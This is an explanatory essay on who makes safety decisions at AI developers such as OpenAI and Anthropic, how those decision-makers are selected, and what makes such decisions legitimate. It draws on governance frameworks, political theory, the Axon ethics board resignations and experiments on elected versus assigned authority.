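# Legitimacy of safety decisions at AI developers and how their decision-makers are selected

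## Which safety decisions AI developers take, and who takes them

A safety decision at an AI developer is a decision to train, use internally, release, restrict, delay or pause an AI system on grounds of risk. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic take these decisions themselves. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaches its own written policy. The company that built a model still makes the first judgement on whether it is safe enough.

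This gives a few people a good deal of responsibility. An engineer may have to stop work because an executive has paused a model, and a hospital may have to defend its network against a model that the same executive has released. Social scientists say a decision has perceived legitimacy, or acceptance, when the people affected treat it as binding or fair, even if they would have decided otherwise. Their acceptance may depend on who decided and how that person came to hold the post. Judging whether the right people decide requires knowing who does, and the public record on that is patchy.

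### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that it now cuts off from the live internet, and the decision is whether training may continue and under what containment. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. During external deployment, the model is available to customers and the public. A company can pause at any stage, and at external deployment it can also release the model but withhold some of its functions.

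OpenAI ties these decisions to capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on risks of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The policy tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad goal alone.

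If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. A finding about what a model can do is therefore a safety decision, because it changes what the company may do next. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

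People can hold four rights over any of these decisions. Someone with the right to advise assesses the model and recommends a course of action, which others may ignore. Someone with the right to decide settles the matter and answers for the result. Someone with a veto can block or reverse another person's decision, which stands if they do nothing. The right to publish a judgement of a decision affects the model only indirectly, through reputation and political pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

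### Who has the final say at OpenAI

Phrases such as "sign off" and "final say" blur the differences between these rights, which has caused confusion about OpenAI. Press accounts have said that the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board's committee for overseeing safety, has the final say on releases, but OpenAI's own policy appears to give that power to the chief executive.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff test a model and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership",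 defined by OpenAI as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who decides whether to proceed and accepts any remaining risk.

OpenAI's leadership may decide without the advisory group's advice, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster" by withholding it. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a given model when that is in doubt.

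The board sits above the chief executive. Under OpenAI's April 2025 text, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Six months later, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum explicitly gave the committee itself authority to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that would otherwise meet OpenAI's thresholds.

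The two descriptions therefore concern different powers. The chief executive or a delegate decides on a release, and the committee can veto it. The committee has the "final say" in the sense that nobody inside the company can overrule its veto, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the committee must approve each release. Stokel-Walker's account of the memorandum mentions no such requirement, so if the committee stays silent, the chief executive's decision takes effect.

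How useful a veto is also depends on what its holder knows. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that in the earlier version of this chain, the board relied on the company's internal safety groups to learn of a danger, and the advisory group could recommend doing nothing if it concluded that a risk was no real problem. The 2025 version only partly fixes this weakness. The committee can now demand information, but the framework directs that demand to leadership, whose decision the committee is reviewing. Employees may report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

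OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not name who approves the model, and refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the detail. It does state that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for the purposes of European law.

### The other developers

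Few developers lay out a chain in this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

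In the assessment, decision-making is part of risk governance, along with advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A policy that combined the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 75%, and this gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Only Anthropic documented in any detail an executive whose job is to manage risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero.

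These scores rate documents, and a company might decide carefully but write vaguely, or the reverse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice and that scoring involves judgement. The scores do measure how far an outsider, who has little other evidence, could work out in advance from the documents who will take a decision.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the nearest counterpart to OpenAI's chain. The 2025 version had the chief executive make the determination together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the risk executive for whom Anthropic earned its high mark. Who decides became less clear when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the company's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar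 at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the directors, but that power does not include a veto over a particular release.

The table shows who holds each of the four rights at six developers. OpenAI's row is based mainly on its own framework, and the other rows largely on outside analyses. "Not identified" means that neither Stelling and colleagues' main findings nor Stokel-Walker's article names the holder, though the developer's own policy may.

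| Developer | Advises | Decides | Can veto | Can publish a judgement | Score for an executive risk officer, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board (reversal); Safety and Security Committee (halting a release) | OpenAI publishes its own findings; its framework gives outsiders no such right | 0% |
| Anthropic | Not identified | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy); unclear from the 2026 prospectus | Not identified | Not identified | 75% |
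| Google DeepMind | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 0% |
| Meta | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 0% |
| Microsoft | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 25% |
| xAI | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 0% |

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Two decisions went through OpenAI's decision-making chain in the autumn of 2026. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

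Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August, after an internal evaluation, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The public record does not make clear who assessed the model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, the month before. A spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and said that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain is therefore the person most likely to have overseen the assessment, though this is an inference from the reporting lines.

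Several smaller safety decisions followed. By 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for deployment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was also still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, and many Astra-related research workloads were waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead.

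Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, explained the holds to the press. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Her public explanation does not establish that she made the decision.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company still planned to release Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

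Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have recommended the release, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate should have approved it. The board could have reversed that approval, and the Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release. The public accounts do not confirm which of these people or bodies acted. OpenAI's announcements describe what "we" believe, and they seem to leave open whether Altman or somebody else accepted the remaining risk.

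In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and the framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the update was still under way, so somebody must have judged that the new protections were enough for work on Astra to continue. Whoever made that judgement should be named, but appears not to have been. None of the posts dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, announces a new framework, and in mid-November Stokel-Walker was still describing the old process, in which Altman or a delegate makes the decision.

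### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The second decision, by contrast, was to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI named it in a post of 18 November 2026 and said that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company had published safety documentation for another model of that generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, so the hold did not cover the whole generation.

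The missing names matter more here than in the first case, because two different events would look the same from outside. The advisory group may have recommended against release and the chief executive agreed, which would be ordinary management. Or the chief executive may have wanted to release the model and met resistance from the Safety and Security Committee, which would be the committee using its veto. OpenAI describes the hold as its own choice, which fits the first explanation better, but it does not say who assessed, recommended or decided. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold a model back for safety reasons, but very weak evidence that anyone there can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

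In the same November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. The post's wording does not make clear whether this review has become optional or whether OpenAI was describing a wider set of determinations, including routine ones during research that never needed the group's attention.

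### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) examines gaps of this kind. It relies on argument and historical comparisons, and does not measure how staff or the public react to decisions. It centres on a demanding definition of control. To have control, a person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping it can still change the outcome, and must be accountable for failing to do so when it was required. Under this definition, warning, auditing and recommending do not count as control, and control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can step in beforehand.

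Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which is only the ability to monitor or switch off a system. Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 as a way to track and stop AI workloads, is a form of technical control. Institutional control covers who may order the stop and whether that person has the information, independence and time to do so.

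They put three questions to every developer:

1. Which people within the company have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they think it wrong?
3. What happens once AI systems are building new ones faster than people can check them?

They think a proper answer has to include a person, a date, a measurable number (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge) and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Admitting that no such use or test has happened also meets the last requirement. They don't accept a committee or a job title as the owner of a decision, because either can leave nobody responsible.

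Naming a person could invite scapegoating, and a chief executive facing personal blame might hold back models that would do more good than harm. To guard against scapegoating, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the record also show who supplied evidence and who objected. Only an independent supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. Any later review would judge how the decision was taken, and the decision-maker could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The proposal relies largely on the reviewers' good sense to address the worry about excessive caution.

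By this standard, OpenAI's answer to the first question is incomplete. Its framework assigns the decision to an office and lets the holder pass it to an unnamed delegate, and neither Astra decision was publicly attributed to a named person. On the second question, outsiders can test OpenAI's models if the company invites them, but the framework gives them no power to stop a release. On the third, OpenAI is better prepared than one might guess. Its framework defines the Critical level for AI self-improvement partly as AI causing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that point development is to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, though the framework doesn't name the person who would have to order the halt.

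## What it means for a safety decision to be legitimate

Most people affected by a safety decision go along with it. Some do so because they think the decision-maker had the right to make it. Others do so because they like the result or see no way to resist, and they may stop as soon as a decision goes against them or resistance becomes easier.

### Acceptance and deserved legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimate" for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which make rules for much of the world although no electorate chose them. Such a body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. For safety decisions, the sociological sense corresponds to acceptance. The normative sense corresponds to deserved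 legitimacy, which a decision has if people have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do.

Acceptance and the right to rule can exist without each other. Staff may support a founder's reckless release, or revolt against directors who were right to stop one. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who disagree about the WTO's legitimacy are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many others believe it does. A survey of OpenAI's staff could measure how far they accept the company's authority, but not whether the company deserves that acceptance.

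*Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) similarly distinguishes between companies that meet their stakeholders' expectations and companies that only appear to their stakeholders to do so. Meeting those expectations isn't enough to make a company's legitimacy deserved, because stakeholders may expect too little.

### What acceptance is not

Compliance and acceptance can look identical from outside. In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) argued that people obey partly out of habit, personal advantage and affection for a leader, but that even together these motives are an unreliable basis for authority, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. He granted that people often feign loyalty, or submit because they have no acceptable alternative. Philosophers call authority that is merely effective "de facto" authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia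 of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, many philosophers reserve the word "legitimate" for authority that actually has a right to rule.

Weber sorted beliefs in legitimacy by their grounds. People may obey a leader because rules gave that person the office, because custom has long supported the position, or because they are devoted to the leader as an exceptional individual. He called the last charismatic authority and thought it would probably disappear if the leader kept failing to benefit the followers. The founder of an AI company may have charismatic authority as well as the authority of the chief executive's office. Weber deliberately did not judge whether a leader deserves the devotion, and he was willing to put a possible swindler in the same category as heroes and prophets.

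*Why People Obey the Law*, by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reports that people obey the law mainly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, not because they fear punishment. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) defines legitimacy as the property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just, so that they defer to it voluntarily. Tyler's evidence comes from the law and may not fully apply to AI developers, because an engineer can leave an employer far more easily than a citizen can leave a legal system.

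In *The Work of Legitimacy*, Eyal and Fu (2025) argue that belief is a weak basis for a theory of legitimacy. They find Tyler's account circular because it explains legitimacy by people's experience of fairness, and calling a system fair is already close to calling it legitimate. They also doubt that an observer can tell whether someone obeyed in a given case out of belief or for another reason. This second problem is smaller when people think a decision is wrong and could resist it at little risk. If they still go along with it, belief in its legitimacy is a better explanation than fear.

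Eyal and Fu also draw on the sociologist Ivan Szelenyi's distinction between a ruler's staff, who pass on and enforce commands, and the wider population, who often obey because they are helpless. An AI developer's researchers can quit or refuse to run an experiment, but people exposed to a released model are not asked to do anything they could refuse, so their silence is poor evidence that they accept the release.

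Accepting a decision differs from agreeing with it because acceptance needs a reason that does not depend on thinking the decision is good. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the ones he considers useless. Outsiders take no orders from a developer, so for them the equivalent is a reason not to obstruct what it does.

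Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, treat trust in an authority and a felt obligation to obey it as two parts of legitimacy. Someone at an AI developer can have one without the other. An engineer may trust the chief executive's judgement about cyberattacks and still think that no one person should decide alone, while a colleague with little trust in that judgement may feel obliged to follow it because the company set out in advance who would decide.

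A decision's legality depends on whether the decision-maker had the power to make it under the law and the company's own rules. Legality does not ensure that people will accept the decision. OpenAI's directors were within their legal powers when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but staff did not accept it. Legality also does not make a decision deserve acceptance. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states created it lawfully, since some of those states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. One can similarly ask what right a company's founders or shareholders had to give its directors power over risks to everybody else.

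Acceptance also varies in how long it lasts. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) identifies three main forms of legitimacy in research on organisations: pragmatic, which rests on the audience's self-interest; moral, which rests on approval; and cognitive, which rests on people understanding an organisation and taking it for granted. A customer who supports OpenAI's release decisions because it wants the models may withdraw that support when OpenAI withholds one. Buchanan and Keohane would not count such support as a judgement of legitimacy, because they treat legitimacy as a moral notion that cannot rest on self-interest.

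### Judging institutions that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane do not require an unelected institution to be fully just. People disagree about justice, and refusing to support every imperfect institution would remove the means of making things better. They use three tests:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should be significantly better.
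- Its conduct must broadly match its declared procedures and goals, which they call integrity.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets, though exceptional circumstances can excuse a failure to meet one. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states.

AI developers are companies with owners and customers, so the comparison is loose. The integrity test transfers best, because developers publish procedures for their own safety decisions, but outsiders often cannot apply it. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed who accepted the remaining risk of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot confirm that the right person did. Buchanan and Keohane expected insiders to know more than outsiders, but they would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information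 needed to judge it. OpenAI's two unattributed decisions in one autumn count against it on this test, but they are weak evidence of persistent withholding.

How an institution selects its members matters in one of the essay's examples, though it is not one of the three tests. By 2006 the United Nations Commission on Human Rights had lost its credibility because its members included notorious abusers of human rights, and Libya had chaired it in 2003. People could doubt the commission's judgements without reading them because they knew who sat on it. Its 53 members came from slates that regional groups put forward. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, proposed replacing it with a smaller council whose members would each need two-thirds of the General Assembly's votes.

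### Two committees

Suppose two committees at one developer review the same model, approve its release, and publish identical reasons. The chief executive picked the members of one committee, and an outside official drew the members of the other by lot from a list of qualified people with no ties to the company. Could anyone have a good reason to accept the lottery committee's approval but reject the other's?

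How a safety committee's members were chosen seems not to matter to someone who can check the committee's published reasons, because it changes neither how safe the model is nor how good the reasons are. Most people can't check them, and for them the way members were chosen may be a clue to whether the reasons are sincere and complete. People could also object to a committee chosen by an executive without doubting its judgement, on the ground that those who bear a risk have a rightful claim, or standing, to influence who decides on it.

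The two grounds for objecting lead to different conclusions if a later investigation proves beyond doubt that the release was safe. Anyone who rejected the executive's approval only because the selection process made them doubt its quality should drop the objection, while someone who objected that the executive lacked standing to decide can maintain it.

### The evidential argument

The case for treating selection as a clue has three premises and a conclusion:

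1. People outside a developer cannot check for themselves whether a model is safe enough.
2. The way the developer chose its decision-makers is evidence of their competence and of where their loyalties lie.
3. People who cannot check a decision should accept it more or less readily according to the evidence about whoever took it.
4. Their acceptance should therefore vary with the selection of the decision-makers.

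The best objection to the first premise is that outsiders can together check a good deal. Buchanan and Keohane describe how campaign groups, experts and journalists each gather part of the truth about an institution. Its officials never know when somebody will put the parts together, which gives them a reason to behave well. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that resists such scrutiny to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer can fairly conclude that the car is bad. But a sensible buyer would also want to know who chose the mechanic, so outside checking still leaves the question of how the checkers are selected. Scrutiny also takes time, and it may find a problem only after a release that the developer cannot undo.

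One objection to the second premise is that a person's record is much better evidence than how they were appointed, since a chief executive may pick a stubborn critic and a lottery may pick somebody timid. This is a good reason to give selection little weight once a body has a record. But a new committee has no record, and for most safety decisions at AI developers, outsiders have no record of who argued for what.

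The third premise is the weakest because it equates accepting a decision with being confident that it is correct, and people can have reason to accept decisions they doubt. If engineers followed only the pauses they found convincing, no pause would work, so a mediocre committee that everyone obeys might be safer than a good one that nobody obeys. Buchanan and Keohane similarly hold that an institution's benefits can give people a reason to comply that does not depend on any particular rule. The evidential argument therefore holds only in part. How the committee is selected affects how much good people can expect from obeying it in general, but it need not affect whether they should obey it today.

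### What a clearance is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the selection of reviewers could matter. Suppose that 80% of the models that come up for review are safe. An honest reviewer clears 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones. A captured reviewer, whom the company chose for compliance, clears everything.

Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe. The honest reviewer clears 760 of the safe models and 20 of the 200 unsafe ones, so 97.4% of the cleared models are safe. The captured reviewer clears all 1,000, so a clearance leaves the probability that a model is safe at 80%. If an outsider thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be honest or captured, the expected numbers are 780 safe models out of 890 cleared, or 87.6%.

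Unlike an approval, a refusal proves that the reviewer is honest, because the captured reviewer never refuses. The honest reviewer refuses 40 safe models and 180 unsafe ones, so a refused model has an 81.8% probability of being unsafe. That probability is the same however strongly the outsider suspected capture beforehand, unless the outsider was certain of it.

The results reverse for a reviewer who may have been a safety campaigner's pick and, if so, refuses everything.

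| Chance that the reviewer is biased | Bias towards clearing: model safe after a clearance | Bias towards clearing: model unsafe after a refusal | Bias towards refusing: model safe after a clearance | Bias towards refusing: model unsafe after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 81.8% | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| One half | 87.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 80% | Never refuses | Never clears | 20% |

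An outsider who wants to be 95% sure that a model is safe can rely on a clearance only if the chance of capture is below about 11%.

On these assumptions, someone who suspects that OpenAI's reviewers lean towards release should discount the clearance of GPT-6 Astra, but has much less reason to doubt the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. This difference depends on captured reviewers never refusing, and a company might have them refuse occasionally for show. If a captured reviewer refused one model in ten at random, and there were a 50% chance that the reviewer was captured, the probability that a refused model was unsafe would be 62.5%. A company may also delay a product for commercial reasons and claim that it did so for safety.

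### The argument from standing

Releasing a model can endanger people who had no part in the decision. According to the argument from standing, a company that exposes people to a serious risk owes them a say in who imposes it. The people exposed to a model that the executive's committee cleared had no say in who made that decision, so they have a complaint even if the model does no harm.

Nearly everything a company does exposes somebody to some risk, and holding a model back can hurt people too, for instance by delaying a medicine. If every such effect created a claim, nobody could decide anything, so the argument needs a threshold. One candidate is OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Most products would fall well below it.

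The claim that people are owed a say at all faces a more serious objection. Buchanan and Keohane deny that a global institution must give everyone it affects an equal say, because the world has no electorate or political structure through which people could exercise it, and waiting for these to develop would delay the institution's benefits. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They instead ask that an institution justify itself publicly and let outsiders contest its goals and even whom it answers to.

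This defeats the demand for a worldwide vote on model releases, but it is much weaker against the more modest claim that people at risk should have someone who answers to them. Buchanan and Keohane themselves criticise the World Bank for having long answered chiefly to its biggest donors, because that kind of accountability does not ensure that the people affected by its rules are properly considered. A developer whose safety committee answers only to the chief executive is open to the same criticism.

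The argument also only partly supports the lottery committee. A lottery among qualified outsiders takes the choice away from the chief executive, but people who aren't on the list have no more say than before. If standing is what matters, the people exposed to the risk need a part in drawing up the list or setting its criteria.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and many police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Axon was not a frontier AI developer and the board only advised, but the board's members left a detailed account of when they were willing to accept the company's decisions and when they no longer were.

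The board began with eight members, who were academics, civil-liberties and legal experts, and police professionals. Axon offered each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, according to Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018). Three later appointments added more women and people from minorities, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Board member Barry Friedman applauded the decision in the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The Policing Project, a centre Friedman founded at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff.

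The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot in which police would have used the drone only when it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. On 2 June, days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* notes that the board had never evaluated that use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had begged Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board.

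Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) explains that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Until then they had accepted decisions they disagreed with. They left because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and because the plan depended on the constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

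Their statement does not make clear how far they resigned over the broken procedure and how far over the plan itself. Eight members had opposed the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had been willing to let Axon test the drone. Disagreement over the pilot cannot explain that resignation, though the member may have objected more to the school plan than to the lack of consultation.

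In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith defended the announcement by saying the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. That is a fair reason to discuss an armed drone in public, but a poor one for announcing it without first asking the board the company had promised to consult.

The board's acceptance of Axon's decisions collapsed within days, but the board's powers had not changed. Axon had been free to ignore it since 2018. If the company's decisions deserved less acceptance in June 2022 than people had given them, they probably also did earlier, when relations were good and the company's promise to consult was not yet inconvenient. This is an inference from one case, and nobody appears to have measured what Axon's staff, its police customers or the public thought before and after.

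### The charge of borrowed credibility

Critics of such boards argue that respected people without power give a company credibility it has not earned. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. If an honest reviewer examines every model but the company releases all of them anyway, 80% of the released models are safe, the same share as with a captured reviewer. An outsider who expects 97.4% because of the distinguished names on the board wrongly assumes that its members decide which models are released, when they only advise.

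If the reviewer publishes each verdict, outsiders can tell which models were cleared and which were refused, so they get all the information in the review even if the company ignores it. Axon's ethics board had published reports on earlier subjects and was starting one on the drones when Smith made his announcement. Someone who knew on 2 June only that Axon had an ethics board could easily have assumed that the board supported the plan.

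The record suggests that the members had some influence. In their resignation statement, they also credited the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data. Axon said on the day they resigned that it was halting the drone (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The members could withdraw the credibility they had lent the company, and doing so in public evidently did it some harm.

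The effect did not last. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it described as independent although an Axon executive vice president led the council. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's site, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone too. By then Axon had bought a maker of military drones and was still exploring armed drones. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the old board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop.

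In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, partnered with Axon to begin what they called a limited trial of face recognition on body cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). In the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, and Smith replied that the trial was early-stage field research, not a product launch. Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding carefully, "with insights from our Ethics & Equity Advisory Council". That wording lends the trial the council's credibility without making clear whether its members supported it.

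## Experiments on how choosing decision-makers changes acceptance

The resignations at Axon involved both a broken promise and an unpopular plan, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Experimenters can separate such effects by showing people the same decision, changing only who made it or how that person got the job, and measuring how much acceptance changes. They often vary the selection rule, meaning who chooses a decision-maker, from which candidates, by what criteria, for how long, and who can remove them.

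The participants in these experiments were farmers, students, voters and Facebook users. None of the experiments took place at an AI developer, so any conclusion about AI developers is an inference from other settings.

### Elected and randomly chosen leaders

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied how people respond to a monitor who can punish them. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?*, 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a version of the public goods game. In such games, each player receives tokens worth money and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the organisers usually double and share equally among the players. In a group of ten, a player gets back only a fifth of each token they put in, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing, even though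 the group earns the most when everybody contributes.

*Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* describes an experiment by Baldassarri and Grossman in which some groups of farmers got a monitor by chance and others elected one from among themselves. The farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor than a randomly chosen one. Baldassarri and Grossman take this as evidence that cooperation depends partly on the legitimacy people draw from their position in a group.

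The setting partly resembles a pause at an AI developer, because the monitor put pressure on colleagues who had a financial reason to resist. The farmers also belonged to real organisations, unlike strangers brought together in a laboratory. But voters may pick someone who is more competent or already respected, so in any comparison of elected with randomly chosen monitors, people may be responding to a better monitor rather than to the election.

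Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved a similar problem in the laboratory, although their participants chose a rule, not a person. They had 276 undergraduates at Brown University play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new random pairing each round. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned 10. Defecting earned more whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only about 7% of the students were still cooperating.

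The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut that player's 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 each player earned when both cooperated. Someone who cooperated alone still earned only 10, so even with the fine, cooperating made financial sense only if the partner was about 94% certain to do the same. The computer chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it didn't count them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted, but not exactly how the group had voted.

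To compare groups that voted for the fine with groups that had it imposed on them, Dal Bó and colleagues looked at students who had cast the same vote. Comparing whole groups would be misleading, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like the idea, and such people may be more cooperative anyway. The researchers also ran extra sessions in 2009 with 148 other students, some of whom learned that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. The table shows how many students cooperated once the fine was in force.

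| Student's own vote, and period | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Computer imposed it, and students knew at least two had voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, first round after the vote | 82% | 58% | 63% |
| Against, first round after the vote | 41% | 42% | 35% |
| For, all ten rounds after the vote | 72% | 40% | 50% |
| Against, all ten rounds after the vote | 44% | 26% | 22% |

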